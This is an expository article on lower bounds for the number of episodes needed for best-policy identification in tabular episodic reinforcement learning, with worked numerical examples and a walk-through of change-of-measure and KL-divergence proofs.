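# Lower bounds on the episodes needed to identify a good policy in tabular reinforcement learning

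## What is being counted, and what does a lower bound claim?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trying actions in an environment and observing the outcomes and rewards. The environment is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In an episodic MDP, the environment resets after a fixed number of steps. A tabular MDP has finitely many states and actions and no assumed structure linking them, so experience in one state gives no information about any other.

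If an algorithm is guaranteed to identify a good policy within some number of episodes, with only a small chance of error, that number is an upper bound on the episodes needed. A lower bound is a theorem that no algorithm, known or unknown, can meet the same guarantee with fewer than a stated number of episodes. To prove one, we must specify what the agent may do, what counts as success and what we are counting. Papers make these choices in several incompatible ways.

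### The environment

*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) uses a setting that most later work shares. There are S states and A actions, and each episode lasts H stages, where H is called the horizon. At stage h the agent sees its state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r_h(s, a) between 0 and 1, and moves to state s′ with probability p_h(s′ | s, a).

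The subscript in p_h means that transitions can be stage-dependent. The same action in the same state may have different transition probabilities at stage 2 and at stage 7, so the environment contains S·A·H separate probability distributions. With stage-independent transitions there are only S·A distributions, and data on a state-action pair from any stage helps estimate the same one.

A policy is a rule that picks an action (or a probability for each action) at every state and stage. It has to depend on the stage even when the transitions do not. Dann and Brunskill (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of exam tutoring, where the best plan for a student with a given level of knowledge may be spaced practice when the exam is far off and intensive practice when it is tomorrow.

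The value of a policy is its expected total reward in one episode, a number between 0 and H. The optimal value V* is the largest value any policy attains, and the policy gap is V* minus the policy's value.

A small example has three states (start, good, bad), two actions (go, wait) and H = 3. The agent receives reward 1 for each step in the good state and 0 for every other step. Once in good or bad, the agent stays there until the episode ends, whatever it does. In the start state, "wait" keeps the agent where it is. "Go" leads to good with probability p₁ = 0.5 at stage 1 and p₂ = 0.9 at stage 2, and otherwise to bad. The two policies to compare are an early policy, which chooses "go" at stage 1, and a late policy, which chooses "wait" at stage 1 and "go" at stage 2.

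To compute values one works backwards, adding the reward at each stage to the expected value of the next state. At stage 3 the good state is worth 1 and the others 0. At stage 2 the good state is worth 1 + 1 = 2. Hence:

- Early policy: 0 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.0.
- Late policy: from start at stage 2, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Waiting at stage 1 adds nothing, so the value is 0.9.

There are 2⁹ = 512 deterministic policies here (two choices at each of nine state-stage pairs), but they differ in effect only in when the agent leaves the start state. Leaving at stage 3 or never is worth 0. The early policy is optimal, with V* = 1.0, and the late policy has a gap of 0.1. If p₁ drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the early policy's value falls to 0.8 and the late policy becomes optimal. An agent that does not know p₁ must therefore collect enough data to tell these two environments apart, and lower-bound proofs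 derive a minimum number of episodes from this requirement.

### What the agent may do and what it must deliver

The agent learns only by playing complete episodes. In the example, an episode yields one trial of p₁ or one trial of p₂, but not both, because going at stage 1 rules out going at stage 2. If no policy reaches some state with probability above 1/100, a single visit to it takes at least 100 episodes on average. Much of the theory assumes the learner has more access than this. With a generative model, as defined in Jamieson's *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, the learner may query any state-action pair at any time and receive a sampled next state and a reward. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade, 2003) also treats a setting that is more restrictive than episodic learning, because the agent follows one unbroken chain of experience and can never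 return to the start at will.

An identification algorithm consists of an exploration policy for each new episode, a stopping rule, and a recommendation rule that outputs a policy (Kone and Jamieson, 2026, *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*). The sample complexity τ is the number of episodes played before stopping. It is random because the decision to stop depends on the data.

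In best-policy identification, the algorithm must return a policy whose value is within ε of V*. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC (probably approximately correct) if it does so with probability at least 1 − δ on every MDP in a stated class. In the example, either policy is acceptable when ε = 0.2, but returning the late policy is an error when ε = 0.05.

The other task is good-policy identification. In *Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback*, Li and Cheung (2026) require the algorithm to return a policy whose value is at least a threshold μ0, or to answer None if no such policy exists. The early policy qualifies when μ0 = 0.95, but the correct answer is None when μ0 = 1.2. An algorithm that finds an ε-optimal policy does not directly solve this task, because the right ε depends on V*, which the agent does not know.

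The most important part of the PAC requirement is that it applies "on every MDP in the class". An algorithm that plays no episodes and always returns the early policy is certain to be correct on the example, with τ = 0. If correctness on that one environment were enough, no positive lower bound on τ could hold there. But with p₁ = 0.4 and ε = 0.05 the algorithm is always wrong, so the PAC requirement excludes it. A lower bound for a particular environment therefore always depends on requiring the algorithm to be correct in other environments, which it may never encounter.

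An algorithm can also recommend a good policy long before it has enough samples to certify that the policy is good, and sample complexity counts the samples needed for certification. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) gives an extreme example in MDPs that run on without episodes. It constructs an algorithm whose probability of recommending a wrong policy goes to zero on every model. On some of those models, however, no stopping rule that is valid across the whole class is sure to stop in finite time.

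### An algorithm, with numbers

Suppose the agent knows everything about the example except p₁ and p₂, which could be anything between 0 and 1. Set ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05. A simple method is to play the early and late policies n times each and return the one with the higher average. The early policy earns 0 or 2, so its variance is at most 1. The late policy earns 0 or 1, so its variance is at most 1/4. The difference between the averages therefore has standard deviation at most √(1.25/n). If the true values differ by more than 0.05, then under the normal approximation the chance of picking the worse policy is below 2.5% once 0.05 is at least 1.96 standard deviations. That gives n = 1.25 × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 1,921, or 3,842 episodes in all. Halving ε would quadruple the number of episodes.

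A modified algorithm plays the early policy five times before the long comparison, and if all five episodes reach the good state, it stops and returns that policy. The late policy is worth at most 1, so this answer is wrong only if the early policy is worth less than 0.95, which means p₁ < 0.475. In that case, the probability of five successes in a row is below 0.475⁵ ≈ 2.4%. The error probabilities of the shortcut and the long comparison add up to less than 5%, so the modified algorithm still meets the requirement for every p₁ and p₂.

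Its expected number of episodes now varies widely with p₁. At p₁ = 0.5, the shortcut succeeds one time in 32, so the expected number is 5 + (31/32) × 3,842 ≈ 3,727. At p₁ = 0.99, the shortcut succeeds 95% of the time, and the expected number is about 193.

A bound can concern either the expectation of τ or its size with high probability, and these figures show how far the two can differ. At p₁ = 0.99 the algorithm stops after five episodes with probability 95%, but its average is nearly forty times that because of rare, very long runs. Most lower bounds concern the expectation, while many guarantees for algorithms hold only with probability 1 − δ and don't cover the remaining cases. Comparing the two directly is common and usually harmless, but strictly speaking they bound different quantities.

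Lower bounds can be worst-case or instance-dependent. A worst-case (or minimax) lower bound means that for every PAC algorithm, there is at least one MDP with the given S, A and H on which the algorithm needs at least the stated number of episodes. It may need far fewer on easier MDPs of the same size. Bandits are MDPs with one state and one step, whose actions are called arms. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) notes that a worst-case bound on regret in bandits likewise leaves open the possibility of low regret on many or even most other instances.

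An instance-dependent lower bound fixes an MDP, then bounds the number of episodes every PAC algorithm needs on it. Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann (2023), in *Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning*, motivate it with two environments of equal size. In one, transitions are deterministic and a single path gives far more reward than any other, so a few episodes should suffice. In the other, all actions give the same reward, so every policy is optimal, but the agent cannot safely conclude this until it has estimated every policy's value to within ε.

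*Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (2020) counts episodes of H steps each, so τ episodes contain Hτ transitions. A bound proportional to H³ in episodes is therefore proportional to H⁴ in transitions.

### Regret and bad episodes

Identification does not penalize poor performance during learning, but two other criteria do. Regret adds up the policy gaps of all the policies played over T episodes. The older PAC-MDP criterion counts the episodes in which the gap exceeds ε over an endless run, and the agent never has to declare that it has finished.

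Suppose an agent in the example plays the late policy for 100 episodes and the early policy in every episode after that. Its regret is 100 × 0.1 = 10, and its count of bad episodes is 100 at ε = 0.05 and zero at ε = 0.2. If it had instead stayed in the start state throughout the first 100 episodes, its regret would be 100, but its count at ε = 0.05 would still be 100. Under the identification criterion, neither history is penalized until the agent stops and names a policy.

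These criteria can conflict. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) prove in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that no algorithm can guarantee both expected regret that grows more slowly than T and a finite bound on bad episodes for small ε, even for just the class of two-armed bandits. To keep regret growing that slowly on every bandit, an algorithm must try each arm infinitely often, in case the one that looks worse is actually better. If an arm really is worse by more than ε, each try adds a bad episode. Conversely, an algorithm can satisfy the PAC-MDP criterion and still play a policy with a gap above ε/2 in every episode for ever.

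A low-regret algorithm can still be used to identify a good policy. If its regret over K episodes is R, a policy drawn at random from the K it played has an expected gap of R/K. By Markov's inequality, the gap is at most 2R/K with probability at least one half. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) describes a conversion that runs such an algorithm M times independently, tests each resulting policy on N fresh episodes, and returns the one with the best average, for a total of MK + MN episodes. The chance that all M policies have gaps above 2R/K is at most (1/2)^M, which is under 1% for M = 7. N must also be large enough for the test averages to pick out a good policy.

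Some confusion arises because "sample complexity" can mean either τ or the number of bad episodes. In Dann and Brunskill's paper, the upper bound is on the number of bad episodes, but the lower bound, as Darwiche Domingues and colleagues point out, is on the expected number of episodes before the algorithm outputs a policy.

### Origins and notation

Fiechter (1994), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the PAC framework from supervised learning. He let the learner reset to a fixed initial state and required it to find a policy within ε of optimal from that state, with probability at least 1 − δ. His setting used discounted rewards rather than a fixed horizon. Kakade removed the reset and counted the time steps at which the agent fails to act near-optimally. His upper and lower bounds did not match. In 2015 Dann and Brunskill proved the first lower bound specifically for episodes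 of fixed length, with stage-independent transitions. Comparing these results requires converting between reward scales. Kakade normalised rewards by the horizon, and on Dann and Brunskill's scale the H³ in his upper bound becomes H⁶, because the bound also contains 1/ε³ and ε must be divided by H.

These results are usually stated in order notation. The statement τ = O(g) means that τ is at most a constant times g, and τ = Ω(g) means that it is at least a constant times g, where the constant does not depend on S, A, H, ε or δ. The versions with a tilde, Õ and Ω̃, also ignore logarithmic factors. Upper bounds on the number of episodes an algorithm needs use O, and lower bounds use Ω. When both bounds have the same g, they differ by at most a constant factor, or by logarithmic factors if either bound has a tilde.

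Dann and Brunskill's lower bound, which later papers quote as Ω(SAH²/ε² · log(1/δ)), covers only ε below roughly H/35,000 and δ below roughly 0.0002, and it has ln(4/(δ + c)), with c ≈ 0.0002, in place of log(1/δ). This factor rises only from about 9.1 to 9.8 as δ falls from the top of that range to zero, so the theorem does not show that the number of episodes needed keeps growing as the required confidence increases. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues proved a bound with a true log(1/δ) factor, for all δ up to 1/16, and with the larger factor H³SA/ε² for stage-dependent transitions.

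## How does one prove that no algorithm can do better?

To prove a lower bound, one takes two environments that produce similar data but have different correct answers, and calculates how many observations any algorithm needs to tell them apart. The result covers every algorithm, including those nobody has written yet, which checking algorithms one by one could never do.

This is a change-of-measure argument. Lai and Robbins popularized it for bandits in 1985, according to *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016). In *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014), Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier condensed the technical part into a single inequality. Extending that inequality from arms to states, actions and stages gives the bounds for MDPs.

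### Two environments with different answers

The proof counts episodes on a reference MDP, M, and compares M with an alternative MDP, M′, in which the correct answer for M is wrong.

The three-state example from the previous section, with p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, can serve as the reference. An algorithm that returns either the early or the late policy should return the early one here. The alternative changes only p₁, to 0.4, so the algorithm should return the late one.

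Let E be the event that the algorithm returns the early policy, and let δ = 0.05. The PAC requirement applies to both environments, so E must have probability at least 0.95 under M and at most 0.05 under M′. The rest of the argument is about how much data an algorithm needs before its behavior can differ that much between M and M′.

### The divergence between two histories

A history is the full record of states and actions up to the moment the algorithm stops. Each environment, M or M′, combined with the algorithm, gives every possible history a probability. The likelihood ratio of a history is its probability under M divided by its probability under M′. The KL divergence between the two distributions is the average logarithm of this ratio over histories drawn from M. All logarithms here are natural. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as they become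 easier to tell apart.

This looks hard to compute, because the probability of a history depends on the algorithm, which could be anything. But the algorithm's part cancels. Suppose the agent goes at stage 1 of the first episode and reaches the good state. In the second episode it waits, goes at stage 2 and reaches the bad state, and then the algorithm stops. Under M, the probability of this history is a product of

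- the probabilities with which the algorithm chose each action, given what it had seen so far;
- the probabilities with which it continued after episode 1 and stopped after episode 2;
- the transition probabilities 0.5 (for reaching good) and 0.1 (for reaching bad).

Under M′ the product is the same except that 0.4 replaces 0.5. The algorithm's choices depend only on what it has observed, so after the same observations it has the same probabilities of choosing each action and of stopping in both environments. These probabilities cancel, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, however complicated the algorithm is.

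Only a "go" at stage 1 affects the ratio. If it leads to the good state, it adds ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 to the logarithm, and if it leads to the bad state, it adds ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182. Under M both outcomes have probability one half, so each trial adds 0.0204 on average. This is the KL divergence between a coin of bias 0.5 and one of bias 0.4. For two coins the general formula is

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

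The same reasoning works for any pair of MDPs that differ in their transition probabilities. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues prove that

KL(histories) = Σ E_M[N_h(s, a)] · KL(p_h(· | s, a), p′_h(· | s, a)),

where the sum runs over all stages, states and actions. N_h(s, a) is the visit count, meaning the number of times the agent takes action a in state s at stage h before the algorithm stops. Places where the two MDPs agree contribute nothing, however often the agent visits them.

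The formula holds even if the algorithm uses past results to decide when to stop, because it has to commit to each trial before seeing that trial's result. Suppose it plays the early policy until it first reaches the good state. The last trial then always adds 0.223, which is far above the average of 0.0204. But under M there is one failure on average before the first success, and each failure adds −0.182. The expected total is 0.041 and the expected number of trials is two, so the average per trial is still 0.0204. Kaufmann and colleagues use Wald's lemma for this step in bandits, and Darwiche Domingues and colleagues use Doob's optional stopping theorem. Both assume that the algorithm stops with probability one on M. If it doesn't, the expected number of episodes is infinite and any lower bound holds.

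If the rewards are random and their distributions also differ between the two MDPs, the rewards add a term to the divergence. Kone and Jamieson define the local divergence at each stage, state and action as the sum of the divergences between the reward distributions and between the transition distributions. For Gaussian rewards with variance 1, the reward term is half the squared difference between the means, as in the lower bounds of Al-Marjani and colleagues.

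### From histories to answers

The algorithm's answer is a function of its history (and perhaps of some private randomness, which has the same distribution in both environments). Reducing a whole history to one yes-or-no fact, such as whether E occurred, can only discard information. Hence

KL(histories) ≥ kl(P_M(E), P_M′(E)).

This is a case of the data-processing inequality. Kaufmann and colleagues prove it by splitting the histories into those where E occurs and those where it does not. Among histories drawn from M where E occurs, the inverted ratio (probability under M′ over probability under M) averages P_M′(E)/P_M(E). The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average log-likelihood ratio in this group is at least ln(P_M(E)/P_M′(E)). The same argument applies to the other group, with the probabilities that E does not occur. Weighting the two bounds by the groups' probabilities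 under M and adding them gives the formula for kl.

Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, extend the inequality from events to any quantity Z between 0 and 1 computed from the history, replacing the probabilities with expected values of Z. To prove it, they draw a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and consider the event that it is at most Z, whose probability is the expected value of Z. The extension is useful for regret, where Z can be the fraction of rounds in which the agent plays a particular arm.

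In the identification problem, P_M(E) is at least 1 − δ and P_M′(E) is at most δ. The divergence kl(p, q) grows as p and q move apart, so the right-hand side is at least kl(1 − δ, δ). Kaufmann and colleagues bound this further:

kl(1 − δ, δ) ≥ ln(1/(2.4δ)).

Combining everything, when M and M′ differ at only one stage, state and action,

E_M[N_h(s, a)] ≥ ln(1/(2.4δ)) / KL(p_h(· | s, a), p′_h(· | s, a)).

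The log(1/δ) factor in the sample complexity comes from the numerator. A proof that used the cruder Pinsker inequality, kl(p, q) ≥ 2(p − q)², would lose this factor. The right-hand side never exceeds 2, so the resulting bound would stop growing as δ shrinks.

The denominator is the source of 1/ε². For a fair coin and one of bias 1/2 + x, the formula simplifies to

kl(1/2, 1/2 + x) = −½ ln(1 − 4x²) ≤ 2x²/(1 − 4x²).

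If x is at most 1/4, then 1 − 4x² is at least 3/4, and the whole expression is below 4x². In the hard MDPs, x is proportional to ε, so the number of visits is at least a constant times log(1/δ)/ε².

### Flipping a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.5 or 0.6, and an algorithm must decide which, with error probability at most δ = 0.05 in either case. If the coin is fair, the algorithm needs at least ln(1/(2.4δ))/kl(0.5, 0.6) = 2.12/0.0204 ≈ 104 flips in expectation.

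If the second bias is 0.55 instead, kl(0.5, 0.55) = 0.00503 and the bound rises to about 422 flips, so halving the difference between the biases roughly quadruples the number of flips. The bound grows much more slowly with confidence than with accuracy. Each tenfold reduction in δ adds ln 10 ≈ 2.30 to the numerator, or about 113 flips in the 0.6 case.

For two fully specified coins, the lower bound is nearly tight. A simple test flips the coin a fixed number of times and answers 0.6 if more than 55% of the flips are heads. By the normal approximation, it needs about 271 flips. Wald's sequential test, from 1945, updates the likelihood ratio after every flip and stops once the ratio rises above 19 or falls below 1/19. Kaufmann and colleagues note that it minimizes the expected number of flips among all tests with these error probabilities. Apart from a small overshoot at the end, it takes about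 130 flips on average when the coin is fair. The lower bound is also about 130 with the exact value kl(0.95, 0.05) = 2.65, rather than the 104 obtained by rounding that value down to 2.12.

The inverse-square growth requires a coin whose outcome is far from certain. If the reference coin always lands heads, kl(1, 0.9) = 0.105 and kl(1, 0.95) = 0.051, so the bounds are about 20 and 41 flips, and halving the difference only doubles the number of flips. *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2004) describes a bandit algorithm that exploits this by trying every arm a number of times proportional to 1/ε (up to logarithms) and accepting any arm that has succeeded every time. The shortcut in the previous section, which stops after five successes in a row, works the same way. Hard environments for worst-case bounds therefore use transition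 probabilities near one half.

### Choosing the alternative

Every valid alternative gives a valid bound, but some give much stronger bounds than others. In the three-state example, lowering p₁ from 0.5 to 0.4 shows that the algorithm must play "go" at stage 1 at least 104 times in expectation. But the early policy already becomes unacceptable when p₁ is just under 0.425, where its value falls more than ε below the late policy's 0.9. Using that alternative, which is harder to distinguish from the reference, raises the bound to 186. The modified algorithm from the previous section plays the early policy about 1,866 times on this MDP. Much of that tenfold gap arises because the algorithm fixes the length of its main comparison in advance to suit the hardest values of p₁ and p₂.

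Changing several parts of the problem at once can also strengthen the bound. Take two arms whose rewards are Gaussian with variance σ² and whose means differ by Δ. Moving one arm at a time just past the other gives a bound of 4σ²/Δ² · ln(1/(2.4δ)) on the total number of pulls. Kaufmann and colleagues move both arms to the midpoint, very slightly past each other. Each arm moves half as far, so its divergence is a quarter as large, and the bound doubles to 8σ²/Δ² · ln(1/(2.4δ)). A stopping rule that Robbins proposed in 1970 attains this constant as δ goes to zero, so no other choice of alternative could improve it.

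### Many actions, many alternatives

With K actions, the proof needs one alternative for each action. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use a reference bandit in which one arm is slightly better than the rest. For example, suppose arm 1 has bias 0.55 and nine other arms have bias 0.5. If the answer must be within 0.04 of the best, only arm 1 is acceptable. For each of the other nine arms, an alternative bandit raises only that arm's bias to 0.6, making it the only acceptable answer.

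Pulls of arm 3 don't help to detect the alternative for arm 7, because arm 3 has the same distribution in both environments. The formula for the divergence therefore contains only the pulls of arm 7, and the algorithm must make at least 104 of them in expectation. The same holds for each of the nine arms, and no pull counts toward more than one arm, so together they require about 935 pulls. The algorithm must also rule out that arm 1 has a bias of 0.45, which would make it the wrong answer. This takes another 106 pulls, for a total of about 1,041.

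In general, the bound is proportional to K log(1/δ)/ε². Mannor and Tsitsiklis cite an algorithm, median elimination, that needs only a constant times this number.

The factor K log(1/δ) disappears if the algorithm is given more information in advance. Suppose it is told that exactly one arm has bias 0.6 and the rest have 0.5, but not which arm. Raising arm 7 to 0.6 now requires lowering arm 1 to 0.5, so pulls of arm 1 also help distinguish the two environments. About 105 pulls of arm 1 are enough to satisfy the inequalities for all nine alternatives. For this kind of problem, Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove matching upper and lower bounds proportional to (K + log(1/δ))/ε², because the algorithm has to search through the arms but confirm only one of them with high confidence.

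Another reference gives all ten arms bias 0.5, and each alternative raises one arm to 0.6. With ε = 0.05, every answer is correct on the reference, but the algorithm still has to explore because it must also be correct on the alternatives.

The answer in this version can be a randomized policy, such as one that plays arm 3 with probability 0.7 and arm 4 with probability 0.3. If arm k is the good one and the policy plays it with probability w, the policy's gap is 0.1 × (1 − w), which is below 0.05 exactly when w exceeds ½. (Darwiche Domingues and colleagues count a gap of exactly ε as an error, so w = ½ is an error.) Let E_k be the event that the returned policy plays arm k more than half the time. Its probability must be at least 1 − δ in the alternative for arm k. On the reference its probability is unknown, but a policy can play at most one arm more than half the time, so the ten probabilities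 add up to at most 1.

The proof then uses another simple bound, kl(p, q) ≥ (1 − p) ln(1/(1 − q)) − ln 2. Applying it to each arm and adding the results gives

0.0204 × E[total pulls] ≥ (K − 1) ln(1/δ) − K ln 2.

For K = 10 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 20.0, so the algorithm needs at least 981 pulls in expectation, nearly as many as before. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues apply this argument to MDPs, using an environment that behaves like a bandit with a number of arms proportional to HSA.

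### The older proofs

Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved their bandit theorem without the KL formula. They suppose, for contradiction, that the algorithm pulls some inferior arm only a few times on average in the reference bandit. They consider three events under the reference: the number of pulls of that arm is at most four times a chosen limit, its proportion of successes stays close to one half throughout, and the algorithm returns the reference's best arm. Each has probability at least 3/4, so all three occur together with probability above 1/4. Whenever they do, the history is at least 4δ times as probable under the alternative as under the reference. The algorithm therefore returns the wrong arm in the alternative with probability above 4δ × 1/4 = δ, which contradicts the PAC requirement.

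This gives the right dependence on K, ε and δ, but the constants are poor. The proof requires δ below about 0.0046. With δ = 0.001 and the biases used above, it gives a lower bound of 5.5 pulls for each inferior arm, while the KL argument gives 296.

Several earlier researchers, including Dann and Brunskill, used Mannor and Tsitsiklis's theorem to prove lower bounds for reinforcement learning. They constructed an MDP that contains many separate bandits, argued that finding a good policy means solving those bandits, and applied the theorem to lower-bound the number of samples each bandit requires. The theorem covers algorithms that select a single arm, possibly at random, but not algorithms that return a mixture of arms. Dann and Brunskill's bound therefore covers only algorithms that return a deterministic policy.

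Darwiche Domingues and colleagues apply the change of measure directly to the MDP. Their proof is self-contained, so a reader can trace every constant in the final bound. It also covers algorithms that return randomized policies. The older theorem could be applied to these in the bandit above, with the extra step of replacing the randomized policy with the arm it plays most often. The direct argument also counts visits by stage as well as by state and action, which matters when transitions depend on the stage.

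## Why must an algorithm pay for every state, action and stage?

Ten arms required about 1,000 pulls in the previous section because each arm needed its own test. In the MDP that Darwiche Domingues and colleagues constructed for their lower bound, each arm is a combination of a stage, a state and an action.

Their theorem covers any algorithm that is (ε, δ)-PAC for best-policy identification on all finite episodic MDPs, including those with stage-dependent transitions. For ε ≤ H/24 and δ ≤ 1/16, there is an MDP with S states, A actions and horizon H on which

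E[τ] ≥ H³SA/(3456 ε²) · ln(1/δ).

The theorem also assumes at least six states, at least two actions and H ≥ 4, and the states must fit into a tree that the agent can cross in a third of the episode. A weaker version, covered at the end of this section, doesn't need the tree assumption.

The MDP does not depend on the algorithm. Every answer is correct in this MDP, as in the bandit with ten equal arms, and an algorithm needs the episodes only to rule out alternative MDPs in which one policy is better than the rest.

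### A version with four states

The smallest version has a waiting state, a decision state, a good state and a bad state. Every episode begins in the waiting state, where one action keeps the agent in place and any other moves it to the decision state. From there, every action leads to the good state or the bad state with probability ½ each, and the agent stays in whichever state it reaches until the episode ends. Only the good state gives a reward, and only late in the episode.

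Suppose H = 6, A = 2, and the agent must leave the waiting state at stage 1 or 2. It then acts in the decision state at stage 2 or 3, and reaches the good or bad state by stage 4. The good state gives a reward of 1 at each of stages 4, 5 and 6. The agent chooses when to leave and which action to take in the decision state, so it has four routes. Each has an expected total reward of 3 × ½ = 1.5.

An alternative MDP changes the transition probabilities for only one state, action and stage. Suppose action 2 at stage 3 now leads to the good state with probability 0.7. The route that uses it is worth 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, and the other three are still worth 1.5. Because transitions can depend on the stage, an agent learns nothing about action 2 at stage 3 from taking action 2 at stage 2, however often it does so, and must test all four action-stage pairs. With stage-independent transitions it would have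 only two actions to test, and the bound for that case has H² in place of H³.

### Adding the other states

With more than four states, a tree replaces the decision state. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues took this idea from Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook *Bandit Algorithms* (2020). When the agent leaves the waiting state, it arrives at the root of the tree. Each state above the last level has A children, and action a always leads to child a. From a state on the last level, called a leaf, every action leads to the good or the bad state with probability ½ each, as in the small version.

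The rest of this section uses an example with A = 2, S = 18 and H = 30. Three states are the waiting, good and bad states. The other 15 form a tree with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 8 states, so it has eight leaves. The agent may exit the waiting state at any stage from 1 to 10. If it exits at stage 1, it reaches the root at stage 2, a leaf at stage 5, and the good or bad state at stage 6. If it exits at stage 10, it reaches the good or bad state at stage 15.

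The good state gives a reward of 1 at each stage from 15 to 30, 16 stages in all, so every route has an expected reward of 16 × ½ = 8. Because rewards start only at stage 15, an agent loses nothing by waiting to leave. If rewards started on arrival, an agent that left at stage 1 would collect 25 × ½ = 12.5 on average. An agent that left at stage 10 would average only 16 × 0.625 = 10, even with a 0.625 chance of reaching the good state, so no algorithm would need to investigate the late exits.

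A triple is a choice of stage, leaf and action. The example has 10 × 8 × 2 = 160 triples, and every episode passes through exactly one of them. In the reference MDP, the probability of reaching the good state is ½ at every triple. In each of the 160 alternative MDPs, that probability is higher at one triple, and the algorithm has to find that triple.

In general, let W be the number of exit stages, d the number of levels in the tree, L the number of leaves, and R = H − W − d the number of rewarding stages. There are n = WLA triples. The 2021 paper allows waiting up to and including stage W, which strictly gives W + 1 exit stages. *Ask to Learn* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) allows waiting only before stage W, which gives exactly W exit stages and the same bound.

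### The proof

Suppose triple i has the higher probability, ½ + x. The best policy always passes through that triple and has value R(½ + x). The algorithm may return a randomized policy π, which passes through triple i with probability P_i(π). Its value is R(½ + x P_i(π)), so its gap is Rx(1 − P_i(π)).

The proof sets x = 2ε/R, which makes the gap 2ε(1 − P_i(π)). The returned policy is therefore acceptable exactly when P_i(π) exceeds ½, as with randomized answers in the ten-arm bandit. In the example with ε = 1, x is 2/16 = 0.125. The best policy is worth 10, and a policy that always misses the triple is worth 8.

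All the MDPs in the family are identical until the agent acts in a leaf, which it does once per episode. P_i(π) therefore depends only on the policy, not on the MDP. Every episode passes through exactly one of the n triples, so the probabilities P_i(π) add up to 1. At most one of them can exceed ½, so no policy is acceptable in two of the alternatives.

Let E_i be the event that the algorithm returns a policy with P_i(π) > ½. As in the bandit, E_i has probability at least 1 − δ under alternative i, and on the reference MDP the probabilities of all n events sum to at most 1.

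The reference MDP and alternative i differ only at triple i. With N_i for the number of visits to that triple, the inequalities from the previous section give

E[N_i] · kl(½, ½ + x) ≥ (1 − P(E_i)) ln(1/δ) − ln 2,

where the expectation and P(E_i) refer to the reference MDP. When x is at most ¼, the divergence on the left is at most 4x² = 16ε²/R². The condition ε ≤ H/24 guarantees this, because R is at least H/3.

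It remains to add up the n inequalities. The visit counts sum to τ, because each episode contributes one visit to one triple. Hence

E[τ] ≥ R²/(16ε²) · [(n − 1) ln(1/δ) − n ln 2].

The algorithm can skip testing only one triple. If it returns the route through triple 1 whenever it finds nothing unusual, it is correct in the alternative for triple 1 without testing that triple. It still has to test the other 159, and each episode tests at most one of them.

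For δ ≤ 1/16, ln 2 is at most a quarter of ln(1/δ). If there are also at least four triples, the expression in square brackets is at least half of n ln(1/δ), and

E[τ] ≥ WLA · R²/(32ε²) · ln(1/δ).

Darwiche Domingues and colleagues set W = H/3 to express this in terms of S and H. More exit stages would create more triples but leave fewer rewarding stages. WR² is largest at W = (H − d)/3, which is close to their choice when the tree is shallow. Since the tree has at most H/3 levels, R is at least H/3. The number of leaves is (1 − 1/A)(S − 3) + 1/A, which is at least S/4. Substituting these values gives the constant 3 × 4 × 9 × 32 = 3,456.

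Each factor in the theorem comes from a particular part of the construction:

| Factor | Source | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Exit stages, W | 10 |
| S | Leaves, L | 8 |
| A | Actions in each leaf | 2 |
| H²/ε² | Inverse square of the change in probability, 1/x² | 64 |
| log(1/δ) | Required difference in the algorithm's answers | 3.00 |

Multiplying the entries in the last column and dividing by 8 gives the bound in terms of W, L and R. If the good state gave reward only once, at the end of the episode, x would be 2ε for any horizon, and the H² factor would disappear. When the rewarding period is long, a small change in probability has a large effect on total reward, so the algorithm has to detect smaller changes.

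### The bound in numbers

For A = 2, S = 18, H = 30, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem as stated gives

30³ × 18 × 2/3456 × ln 20 ≈ 843 episodes.

The sharper line, with the actual 10 exit stages, 8 leaves and 16 rewarding stages, gives

10 × 8 × 2 × 16²/32 × ln 20 ≈ 3,835 episodes.

The stated constant is lower because it counts S/4 = 4.5 leaves instead of 8, and H/3 = 10 rewarding stages instead of 16.

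Halving ε to 0.5 halves x to 0.0625 and multiplies both figures by four, to about 3,370 and 15,338. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.005 only raises 3,835 to about 6,782. Adding a fifth level to the tree gives 34 states and 16 leaves, and raises 3,835 to about 6,740. This is less than double because the agent needs an extra stage to cross the tree and so has one fewer rewarding stage.

Even 3,835 is well below what the argument supports. Keeping the expression in square brackets, instead of replacing it with half of n ln(1/δ), gives 5,847. Also using the exact divergence, kl(0.5, 0.625) = 0.0323, instead of its upper bound of 0.0625, gives about 11,324, more than 13 times the figure from the stated theorem.

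For this family of MDPs, 11,324 is not far from the number of episodes needed. Suppose an algorithm is given everything except which triple, if any, has the higher probability. It can apply Wald's sequential test to one triple at a time, using the likelihood ratio of probability 0.625 to probability 0.5. If the ratio reaches 16,000, the algorithm stops and returns the route through that triple. If the ratio falls to 1/25, it rejects the triple and tests the next one. If it rejects all 160, it returns any route.

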